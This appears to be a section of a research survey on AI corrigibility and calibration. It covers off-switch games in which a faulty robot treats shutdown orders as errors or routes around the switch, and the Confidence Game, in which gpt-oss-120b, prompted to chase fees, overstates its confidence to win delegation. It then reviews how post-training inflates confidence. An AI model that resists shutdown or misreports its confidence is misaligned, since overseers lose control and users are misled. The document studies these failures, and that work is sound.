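*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders but may disobey them. The robot treats each order as evidence about what the human wants, then does what seems best for her. If its model of her is right, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and the two do equally well only if she never makes mistakes. This is an instance of Good's result, with the orders as the free evidence.

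The model is unlikely to be entirely right, though. Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys less than it should when its model leaves out something the human cares about, and obeys more when its model includes things the human doesn't care about. For example, an invoice agent whose model left out late deliveries would treat the manager's vetoes over them as mistakes. Milli and colleagues recommend that designers err on the side of obedience.

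Carey (2017) uses this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* to object to the off-switch result. The off-switch game is built on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a robot tries to serve a human whose goals it has to infer. Carey argues that an off switch is for cases where something else has gone wrong, so the robot's willingness to obey shouldn't depend on everything else being right.

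He demonstrates the failure with a sign error. In his game, a risky action is worth 2 to the human half the time and −50 the other half, and a safe action is always worth 1. Only the human knows which case holds. In 10% of games, the robot's reward function has the wrong sign in one place, so the robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. It prefers the risky action in both cases, and no order can change its choice. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game, while the most she can gain in any game is 2.

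Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty robot sees no case in which switching off would be best, and its model allows for occasional human errors, so it treats an order to switch off as an error. Carey notes that a wrong prior (the robot's starting beliefs about what the human wants) can produce the same failure. Suppose the invoice agent starts out certain that a supplier's invoices are good when half of them are bad. Its p is 1, so h − p is never positive and the agent never gains by asking.

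If designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can do well again by ordering the safe action and telling the robot to shut down if it disobeys. This earns her 1 in 90% of games and 0 in the rest. But a faulty robot will take a route that avoids the switch if one leads to its goal.

Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when nothing is wrong with it, so the human gains nothing. If the reward equals what the robot expects from carrying on, the robot accepts shutdown when avoiding the switch would leave it even slightly worse off, and avoids the switch when doing so would leave it even slightly better off.

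The two positions are compatible. Carey accepts that the off-switch theorems hold for a robot with no errors in its prior or reward function, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warn about overconfident agents. They disagree about what to rely on. Carey wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the robot is badly wrong. His case is stronger for agents trained with a penalty for asking, because, as the previous section explained, an agent can become wrongly sure because it has stopped asking.

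### The Confidence Game

So far, the agent's goals have mostly matched the human's. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee whenever the human relies on it, whether or not it succeeds. This agent resembles the invoice agent that earns 1 for every payment it completes.

A user faces two tasks in turn. She can do each task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay the agent a fee to attempt it. In the experiments, success is worth 1, her effort is valued at 0.5, and the fee is 0.1. The agent privately learns its chance of success, which is 0.85 on an easy task and 0.15 on a hard one, and then reports high or low confidence. Doing the task herself leaves the user with 0.5, so she gains by delegating only if the agent's chance of success is above 0.6. The agent usually loses the fee when it reports low confidence, which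 is much like being penalized 0.1 for a query.

The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether it is able or less able. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever earns the most fees. 80% of tasks are easy for an able agent, but only 20% are for a less able one. The user revises both beliefs after seeing the report and, if she delegated the task, the result. If she does the task herself, she never finds out how the agent would have done.

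*Cheap talk* is economists' term for a message that is free to send and that nobody can verify. In the classic model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, which Arghal and colleagues build on, such messages become less informative as the sender's and receiver's interests diverge, until they carry no information. Repeated dealings can help, because a sender may tell the truth now to be believed later. The question is whether the agent's concern for its reputation is enough to keep it honest.

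Honest reporting by the strategic agent is not an *equilibrium* in this game, meaning a situation in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. On the last task the agent has no future fees to protect, so if high reports earn the fee, it always reports high. On the first task, suppose the user expects every agent to be truthful. She then takes a high report to mean an easy task and attributes any failure to the 15% chance of bad luck that honest agents also face, so she learns nothing about honesty from a failure. A strategic agent with a hard task can therefore report high, collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation, so it has no incentive to report truthfully.

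How often the agent bluffs on the first task depends on what a failure would do to its reputation. Arghal and colleagues work this out for a user who delegates after a high report and not after a low one:

- If the user would still trust the agent after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task.
- If she would trust it after a success but not after a failure, the agent weighs the fee now against the likely loss of the next one. Let w be the weight it puts on the first fee and 1 − w the weight on the second. A bluff gains w and has a 0.85 chance of losing 1 − w, so it bluffs every time if w is above about 0.46. Below that, it bluffs on only some hard tasks.
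- If even a successful bluff would lose her trust, it bluffs every time only if the first fee matters more to it than the second.

A patient agent still can't stop bluffing altogether, because if it did, the user would go back to blaming failures on bad luck, and bluffing would be safe again. The agent bluffs most freely when the user trusts its honesty so much that she would forgive a failure.

The agent may also report less confidence than it has. In the invoice example, it had a reason to do this when the query price was too low, because it gained by asking. In the Confidence Game, it gains by under-reporting only if the user thinks a task is at least as likely to be easy after a low report as after a high one. The strategic agent then reports low on every easy task and high on some hard ones. Because honest agents always report high on easy tasks, the user can interpret reports this way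 only if she thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest. If she puts the chance of honesty at 0.3, a strategic agent would have to report high on at least 43% of its hard tasks (0.3/0.7). This minimum doesn't depend on the fee, the effort or the value of success.

These results cover two tasks and a user who decides whether to delegate each task by considering that task alone. A user who planned ahead might sometimes delegate just to test the agent.

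### A language model in the agent's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The prompt set out the game's payoffs, told the model that it was a strategic, high-ability agent whose report need not match the truth, and asked it to maximize its total payoff. They did not train the model on these payoffs, so the experiments show how a model reports when told to pursue fees, but not whether training with a query price would lead a model to do the same without instructions.

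In the main experiment, the prompt also gave the model its true chance of success, so poor self-knowledge couldn't explain any misreporting. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail and 98% of those it would probably pass. The 4,000 trials covered 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the first fee. In 75 of these combinations, the model reported high confidence on at least half of the tasks it would probably fail. It under-reported its confidence too rarely to test the theory's predictions about under-reporting.

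The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. In 16 combinations where a strategic agent should always bluff, it did so 72% of the time. Arghal and colleagues trace the shortfall to the model's expectations about the user. The model had to state the payoff it expected from each report, and when the two payoffs differed, it chose the report with the higher one 95% of the time. But when the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at only about 68%. The bluffing rate also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 62% to 86% across four other versions.

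In another experiment, the model had to judge its own chance of success on multiple-choice mathematics questions. It answered each question once with a plain request for its confidence and once inside the game, a comparison that can also help to tell a changed report from a changed belief. There were 1,088 such pairs, drawn from 478 questions:

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
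| Average confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence (confidence minus share right) | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share right when confidence was 0.90 or more | 0.868 | 0.740 |

Overconfidence doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher reported confidence. The rest came from less accurate answers, and Arghal and colleagues couldn't establish why the game lowered accuracy. Accuracy still dropped when they shortened the prompt, allowed longer responses, or removed the instruction to reason about the user.

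The loss of discrimination is the more serious problem for anyone who relies on an ask threshold. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 1, so those reports no longer separated strong answers from weak ones. If a manager accepted every answer with a reported confidence of 0.9 or more, 26% of the accepted answers would be wrong, up from 13%.

Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much a user would lose from the bluffing in the main experiment. She gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task instead of doing it herself and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one, so one successful bluff cancels the gain from almost two easy tasks. On average, a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew how often the agent bluffed could recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information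 she would need to recover the rest.

The 68% figure depends partly on assumptions. Arghal and colleagues measured the model's reports only on the first task and assumed that a strategic agent would always bluff on the second, where about two thirds of the loss occurs. They also assumed that less able agents bluff as often as able ones. When they told the model it was less able, using a different prompt and only 20 of the combinations, its bluffing rate was 11 percentage points lower.

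The harm also depends on the agent's ability. Over ten first tasks, an able agent that bluffs on 56% of its hard tasks gains the user about 2 on the easy tasks and loses her about 0.5 on the hard ones. A less able agent gains her 0.5 on the easy tasks and loses her about 2 on the hard ones. If every agent were strategic, a user who believed the reports would be better off with no agent unless at least 64% of the agents were able.

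## What does training on feedback do to a model's calibration?

The model that bluffed in the Confidence Game had a prompt telling it to pursue fees. Ordinary training can also leave a model overconfident, with no such prompt and no penalty for asking. People often sum this up as "RLHF makes models overconfident", but the phrase covers three separate findings:

- Training on feedback concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers. The invoice agent would assign a higher probability to paying.
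- Reward models give higher scores to confident wording. The agent would print a higher number in its log.
- Grading that checks only whether an answer is right makes a guess worth more than an admission of doubt. The agent would act when it should hold back.

### Sharper answer probabilities

Researchers call a language model that has learned only to predict text, before any feedback training, a *base model*. Base models are often well calibrated, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Text prediction training penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the text that came next. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to questions of a certain kind, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Moving some of that probability to other answers would reduce the penalty, so training should teach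 the model to do this, provided it can tell from the question how its own answers will be distributed.

Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many responses to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Models tuned to follow instructions were not reliably calibrated in either case.

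Reinforcement learning has no penalty of this kind. If paying a certain type of invoice is right 70% of the time, the agent earns the most reward by paying every time. Training therefore pushes the probability of "pay" towards 1, and that probability then reflects how often the agent will pay rather than how likely paying is to be right.

OpenAI saw the effect in GPT-4 in 2023. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, which included RLHF, the error rose to 0.074. GPT-4's probabilities were still quite informative. On US medical licensing questions, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while answers from the earlier GPT-3.5 with similar probabilities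 were right 55% of the time.

Sharpening can also be easy to undo. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that a simple temperature correction largely repaired the calibration of an RLHF model. The correction divides the model's log-probabilities by a constant, the temperature, and converts the results back to probabilities that add up to 1. Their temperature of 2.5 would lower an invoice agent's probability for "pay" from 0.99 to 0.86 if the only other option were "hold". With only two options, the correction doesn't change how the invoices rank, so discrimination stays the same. The manager could get the same result by leaving the probabilities alone and raising her ask threshold from 0.9 to 0.996.

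Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, instead asked five RLHF-trained models to state their confidence in their answers to factual questions. They compared this stated confidence with each model's answer probability, which they estimated from how often ten samples agreed. On trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.068, compared with 0.140 for its answer probabilities. For GPT-4, the errors were 0.024 and 0.078.

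There were exceptions. Claude 1's stated confidence was less well calibrated than its answer probabilities on science questions (an error of 0.265 against 0.216). On questions built around common misconceptions, GPT-4's stated confidence still had an error of 0.350, though asking for four candidate answers with a probability for each reduced it to 0.198. All five models are now several generations old, so these numbers don't describe current models. The distinction between stated confidence and answer probabilities still matters, because a query rule can use either.

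### Reward models that favour confident wording

Tian's result shows only that stated confidence was often the better of two measures in the same model, though it is sometimes read as showing that RLHF leaves stated confidence intact. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared two pairs of models, each made up of a model before RLHF and the same model after it. They asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on multiple-choice questions. The models used a wide range of scores before RLHF and mostly high ones afterward.

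To find out why, Leng and colleagues took pairs of responses in which one was known to be better, and attached random confidence scores to them. A high score was between 7 and 10, and a low one between 0 and 3. They then had reward models score the results:

- When they attached a high score to one copy of a good response and a low score to another copy, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score.
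- The reward models also preferred the high score when both copies were of a bad response.
- When the bad response had the high score and the good response had the low one, the reward models chose the bad response much more often than they did without any scores.

The scores were random, so they were unrelated to the quality of the response. Reward models' usual training data contains few responses with explicit confidence scores, so nobody had deliberately trained the reward models to prefer high scores.

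This bias probably isn't the whole explanation for the overconfidence. Calibration also got worse in the standard training run that Leng and colleagues used as a baseline, where the prompts didn't ask for a confidence score and the reward model therefore had few scores to reward. Either a more general preference for assured wording also raised the confidence scores, or something else in the training did.

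One of their remedies retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. With Llama-3-8B on school mathematics problems, this reduced calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73. Another remedy leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, has the reward model score what remains, and compares the result with a running average. The reward then becomes

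x + 2(x − a)(s − 0.5),

where x is the score for the response, a is the running average and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Confidence raises the reward for a response that beats the average and lowers it for one that falls short.

This removes the blanket preference for high confidence, but it still doesn't reward a model most for stating its true confidence. The adjustment is linear in s, so a model maximizes its expected reward by stating 1 if its expected result is above the average, even narrowly, and 0 if it is below. The rule that adds r for a right action and subtracts r for a wrong one has the same flaw. Rewards based on proper scoring rules, such as those of Damani and colleagues, avoid it.

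### Marks that make guessing pay

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. On most benchmarks, a guess can gain a point but never lose one, which is the same flaw Damani and colleagues see in right-or-wrong rewards. Guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than answering "I don't know", which always gets zero.

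Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that says when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher, so developers who choose and train models by such scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for false statements won't help while the main benchmarks still penalize uncertainty, and that the scoring of those benchmarks should change. Experiments by Wang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that models would respond to a stated penalty for errors.

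The argument is about whether a model answers, and does not directly cover the confidence it reports. A model could guess on every question and still report a confidence of 0.003 in its guess at the birthday.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how training that rewards only right answers affects refusals. They used o3-mini to make competition mathematics problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. Two of them checked a sample and found that 87% of the altered problems in it were unanswerable. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Training four open models on ordinary, solvable problems could cut their refusal rates by more than 80%. After training, none of the models refused more than 2% of the unanswerable problems in the main test.

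Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the reward:

| Model | Refused, standard training | Refused, with 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on solvable school problems, before and after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 90%, 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 90%, 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 75% | 83%, 79% |
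| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 80%, 80% |

The increase in refusals carried over to factual questions that have no answer, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 9% to 99%. Even the smallest model, which still answered nearly every unanswerable mathematics problem, went from 16% to 35%. Accuracy on harder problems from a mathematics contest fell by 3 to 10 percentage points, but that test had only 40 problems.

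The restored refusals cover less than they seem to, because refusing a solvable problem still earned nothing, the same as a mistake. A model trained this way does best by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the chance that the problem is unanswerable. If it is almost certain that a problem is solvable, it should guess even with only a 10% chance of being right. The mixture teaches a model to notice missing information, which would help the invoice agent with an invoice that lacks a delivery date, but it wouldn't teach the agent to ask about a complete invoice that it finds hard to judge.

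### Which stage of training does the damage?

Post-training usually has several stages. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate example answers. *Preference tuning* then trains it on pairs of better and worse responses, commonly using direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often comes last.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose developers had released the model at every stage. They asked each version the same 22,267 trivia questions and counted the answers with an average probability per token of at least 0.95. The last column below follows from their counts:

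| Last stage completed | Share of questions answered at 0.95 or more | Number of these answers that were wrong | Share of these answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.8% | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 24.1% | 621 | 12% |
| RLVR | 28.5% | 852 | 13% |

Confident errors became more than 13 times as common, mostly because the final model gave four times as many confident answers. The share of confident answers that were wrong also roughly tripled. Every stage made the problem worse, including supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward, so feedback can't be the only cause. DPO added the most confident errors. Huang and colleagues point out that its training objective always improves when the gap between the better and the worse response widens, however wide it already is. When they capped the gap, confident errors in a Mistral model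 fell by up to 35% compared with ordinary DPO after eight passes through the data, but by only 2% after one pass.

The chat format also contributes to the rise in confident errors. When Huang and colleagues gave three chat models the same bare prompts as the base models, between about half and 85% of the extra confident errors disappeared. This suggests that changes in the models' weights don't account for most of the rise, although Huang and colleagues conclude that they do. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a related finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. An agent may therefore report more confidence in its own decision than it would if someone else had proposed the same action.

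Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-4B, on the same data with different methods. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Average calibration error | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.034 | 0.879 |
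| Reinforcement learning | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues found that calibration error fell under both reinforcement learning and DPO, which they attribute to better accuracy. Only DPO reduced discrimination. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that both methods made confidence less reliable. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers repaired an overconfident model, but more reinforcement learning did not.

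*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) suggests that this is because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces. In the models it examined, those responses already gave the final answer a very high probability. The same training can harm calibration when a model starts with less extreme probabilities. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during training on mathematics problems and found that average confidence rose, as did a measure of overconfidence, from 0.312 to 0.362. That test used problems from a single year of one competition.

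Xie and colleagues also had the model look up documents whenever its confidence in an answer fell below a set level, a rule that closely resembles an ask threshold. Raising that level from 0.1 to 0.9 should have made the model look things up far more often, but the starting model's rate rose only from 25% of questions to 31%, because nearly all its confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the rate from 2% to 84%. A manager whose agent has probabilities as extreme as the starting model's can move her threshold almost anywhere with little effect on how often the agent asks.

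When the system reads the model's confidence also matters. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and measured how sharply each version's probabilities were concentrated before and after it reasoned. Before reasoning, the confidence of the version trained by reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.320, worse than chance, so it tended to be more confident on the problems it went on to fail. After reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of any version's. Taking a majority vote among only the most confident 10% of its attempts raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. If a rule used such an agent's confidence before reasoning to decide whether to ask for help, it would send the human the wrong cases.

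Most of these measurements come from open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, but commercial models can also report badly calibrated confidence. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.329 for GPT-5-mini and 0.270 for GPT-5-nano on one text-rating task. A correction fitted to labelled examples cut these to about 0.03 and 0.01. But the corrected Brier scores were still about 0.23, hardly better than the 0.25 a model would get by always reporting 0.5. The correction fixed the average level of confidence but barely improved the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

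### What carries over to query prices

None of these experiments charged a model for asking a person, so they can't show what a query price does. Like a query price, each of the three causes can reward an agent for seeming sure, but they act on different things and call for different remedies:

| Cause | What it changes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpened answer probabilities | The probabilities behind the agent's choice | Rescale them after training, or fine-tune on correct answers |
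| Reward model that favours confident text | Wording and reported confidence | Retrain the reward model, or score confidence against outcomes |
| Marks that give nothing for admitting doubt | Whether the agent answers | Give credit for asking, or penalize errors |
| Query price that doesn't match the errors people notice | Which side of the ask threshold the report falls on | Change the price, or separate the report from the decision to ask |

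Some evidence suggests that the causes can operate separately. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers and gave it a bonus for using confident language. The calibration error of its answer probabilities rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, which could easily be chance. Training was short and the model resisted the wrong answers at first, so a longer run might have had more effect. Sahoo also didn't measure the model's stated confidence, which a reward for confident language would be most likely to affect.

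Rescaling works less well when a penalty for asking caused the inflation. Suppose the penalty is 0.6, so that the agent gains by acting whenever its belief is above 0.7, and it reports 0.95 on all those invoices. If its beliefs are spread evenly between 0.7 and 1, it will be right 85% of the time. Rescaling would correctly turn 0.95 into 0.85, but the agent would then ask about all of these invoices, including the third on which its belief is above 0.9, because it reported the same number for all of them. And if training continues after the correction, the agent can learn to report whatever number is now rescaled to 0.9.

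A preference for confident text can also distort a query price that is otherwise right. Suppose the reward model adds k times the reported confidence to the agent's reward, the price is 0.2, and people notice every error. To ask, the agent must report less than 0.9, so the most it can earn by asking is just under 0.8 + 0.9k. If it acts, it can report 1 and earn 2p − 1 + k. Acting is better when

p > 0.9 − 0.05k.

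With k at 1, the break-even belief falls from 0.9 to 0.85. Removing the query penalty would raise it to 0.95, so the agent would ask more, but it would still report almost 0.9 on an invoice where its belief is 0.5. Changing the penalty therefore can't make the agent's reported confidence match its belief when the reward model inflates the report.

Right-or-wrong marking affects an agent that can ask for help quite differently from one that can only abstain. If the agent can ask the manager and then act on her answer, asking scores 1 before any penalty and acting alone scores p on average. With no penalty for asking, the agent should therefore ask whenever it is less than certain. With a penalty of 0.2, it should ask whenever p is below 0.8. This threshold is lower than the manager's 0.9 because a mistake scores 0 under right-or-wrong marking instead of −1. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would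 raise the agent's threshold to 0.9.

But if the checker treats a question as a failed answer and ends the task, the agent scores 0 and loses the 1 point it could have earned with the manager's help. This amounts to a penalty of 1 for asking, even if the developers believe they have set none. An agent trained on many such tasks could already be unwilling to ask when it starts work in the manager's office. If its developers then add a penalty for asking and find that it asks less and reports more confidence, they would need to compare it with a copy that had the same further training without the added penalty before attributing either change to that penalty.

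## What has been observed when asking is given a price?

A direct test of whether penalizing requests for help inflates an agent's reported confidence would train copies of the agent with penalties of different sizes. It would record how often each copy asks for help, how often it is wrong, what confidence it reports and what it believes, with belief measured separately from the report. The closest studies each do only part of this. Some train agents with a penalty but don't ask them to state a probability, while others ask for a probability but only mention the penalty in a prompt.

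### Training with a price

The household robot that He and colleagues trained with a penalty for each question is the closest match to the invoice agent. Twelve times a day, the robot decides whether to ask a simulated resident what they intend to do, and then whether to ask which task needs doing. The resident always answers correctly, and the robot can use the answers on later days.

He and colleagues compared eight ways of making this decision. The version prompted with two examples asked more than any other and was accurate. Without examples, the robot also asked often but was less accurate. The version trained by reinforcement learning combined high accuracy with fewer questions. So did one other version, which was trained to minimize a loss with one penalty for asking and another for acting wrongly without asking.

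With the invoice agent's numbers, those charges would be 0.2 and 2. If q is the chance of being wrong without asking, and a is the probability that the model gives to asking, the expected loss is

2q(1 − a) + 0.2a.

This is lowest at a = 1 whenever q is above 0.1, and at a = 0 whenever q is below 0.1. Training therefore pushes the model towards certainty that it should ask, whether its chance of a mistake is 0.11 or 0.9. Asking is the right decision in both cases, but a manager who read a as a measure of doubt couldn't tell a borderline invoice from one the model would probably get wrong.

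The robot outputs only a decision about whether to ask. He and colleagues measured its accuracy and how often it asked, but not its confidence, and they compared methods rather than penalties for asking. Their results can't show whether a higher penalty would make the robot take more risks or become overconfident.

Saketos and colleagues did compare prices, but their router took its confidence values from a separate model that the price never affected.

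### Asking less without a price

Agents can also learn to ask less when asking carries no penalty. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained language models that could use a search engine and run code. A correct final answer scored 1 and a wrong one scored 0, with no deduction for searching.

When training rewards only the final answer, success can reinforce every step, including searches the model didn't need. Kumar and colleagues trained a critic, a component that estimates at each stage the chance that the final answer will be right. Each step's credit is the change it makes in that estimate. Suppose the estimate starts at 0.4, rises to 0.8 when a search finds the right document, and falls to 0.3 when the model copies the wrong fact from it. If the final answer is wrong, the search still gets 0.4, the copying gets −0.5 and the answer gets −0.3. A search for something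 the model already knew would hardly change the estimate and would get almost no credit.

The table compares a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way with the same model trained by an earlier method, Search-R1:

| Training method | Searched when it could answer unaided | Searched when it could not | Accuracy on questions it could answer unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 82.6% | 95.4% | 77.2% |
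| Credit for each step | 38.6% | 97.8% | 87.0% |

Needless searches fell by more than half without any penalty on searching. So if a manager adds a penalty for queries, trains the agent further and gets half as many messages, she can't assume the penalty caused the drop.

Kumar and colleagues defined needless searches broadly, though. They counted a question as one the model could answer unaided if it had been right at least once in five attempts. An invoice agent that is right only one time in five should ask for help, so some of the remaining searches may have been worthwhile.

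Kumar and colleagues also report a "confident-wrong" rate on 200 questions that the original model had failed in all five attempts. The rate was 24% for Search-R1 and 9% for their method. It measures only the share of questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, and they didn't ask the models how confident they were. Their method differs from Search-R1 in how it assigns credit, but it also replaces raw search results with the model's own notes. They acknowledge that comparisons with Search-R1 don't separate the effects of such differences, so the gap can't be attributed to credit assignment, although they say at one point that it can.

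Another of their tests bears on Good's theorem that free evidence never hurts a rational agent. They made the trained model search on 200 questions it could answer without help, and tampered with the results. The model answered 83.0% of the questions correctly when the search returned nothing, but 78.0% when it returned garbled text. A rational agent would have ignored the garbled text and done equally well in both cases.

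### Acting against a stated belief

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, studied agents that gather visual evidence in games. In one game, the agent lifts cups to find a hidden object. Before each move, it lists the answers it still considers possible, such as cups 2 and 4. It then either looks further or gives a final answer, which ends the game.

The simulator can calculate the exact probability of every answer given what the agent has seen. These probabilities correspond to the agent's belief, because they are what its information supports, and the line it writes corresponds to its report. Sin and colleagues picked out the turns on which no answer had reached a probability of 0.95 and the agent's line still listed several possible answers. Before training, agents gave a final answer on 3% to 68% of these turns, depending on the model and the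 benchmark.

The training reward compares each move with the choice of a teacher program that plans ahead using the exact probabilities. When the object is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4, lifting either cup scores about 0. Naming cup 4 scores −7.42, even if the object is there. An unnecessary extra look loses only about 0.2, or 0.5 in one game. The reward therefore penalizes guessing much more than caution, which is the opposite of what too high a penalty on queries would do.

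After this training, the agents gave a final answer on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns. Accuracy rose for all three models on all three benchmarks, by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Training that rewarded only correct final answers lowered average accuracy by 1.0 or 5.1 points, depending on the algorithm.

On new levels of the games used in training, accuracy rose by 18.1 points, mostly because the agents waited for more evidence before answering. Waiting added 26.7 points, but the agents were less accurate than before at a given level of evidence, which subtracted 8.5. They still misread what they saw, and they now acted in line with those misreadings.

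The reward did not depend on the written line, but training still changed it. In comparable positions with several answers still open, the trained agents were less likely to list only one. For one model on the tabletop games, the share of lines listing only one answer in such positions fell from 28.5% to 4.7%. Sin and colleagues point out that each update reinforces the whole turn, both the line and the move.

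This matters for query prices because an agent that decides when to ask gains nothing directly by inflating its report. If rewarding caution in decisions made the reports more cautious, a price that rewards acting over asking might make them less cautious in the same way. Sin and colleagues didn't test this. Their agents had nobody to ask, and a list of possible answers can't be used to measure how far a report exceeds a belief.

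Sin and colleagues also tried rewarding accurate lines directly. For one 4-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of exactly right lines on the training games from 39% to 57%. Accuracy hardly changed on those games, however, and fell from 55.5% to 45.8% on a benchmark of simulated kitchen tasks. The agent had started to rely too much on its line. When the line named one answer but the evidence still allowed several, the agent gave a final answer 95% of the time, compared with 44% without the extra reward.

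Penalizing caution only lightly also had a drawback. The trained agents ended 19% of the games in the training set without an answer, compared with 7% before training. Nearly all of these were in MineSweeper, where the agents kept making moves that gave them no new information.

### Prices stated in the prompt

More experiments have stated a penalty in the prompt than have trained a model with one, because changing a prompt is much easier. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told models that they would score 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for abstaining. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above t. If abstaining stands in for asking a manager who is always right, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 is like cutting the penalty for asking from 0.5 to 0.1, so the model should abstain more.

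Moon tested 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 factual questions. Some prompts also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The average abstention rates were:

| Prompt | No scoring rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

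At t = 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Abstention with the line was already 93%, which left little room for a rise, but four other models that abstained 38% to 66% of the time with the line increased their rate by at most 3.4 points.

Without the extra line, models also declined some questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40% for one version. No sensible rule for deciding when to answer would produce this pattern if the model's belief about the answer stayed the same.

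*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* found that models were similarly sensitive to layout. The models had to diagnose why a simulated robot had failed, and could answer that the cause was impossible to determine. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested, moving that option from last to first in the list cut its use from 78–100% to 0–6%. The stated price of a question had no such effect on how often the models asked.

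Ignoring the price of a question can raise the total cost. In that study, a correct repair costs 1 and a wrong one costs 11, including the repair that follows. A model that is right 40% of the time has an expected cost of 7.0 if it acts alone. Asking lowers the expected cost to 5.4 if a question costs 3, but raises it to 12.4 if a question costs 10. The models' stated confidence couldn't have helped them decide whether to ask, because it was unrelated to whether their diagnoses were right.

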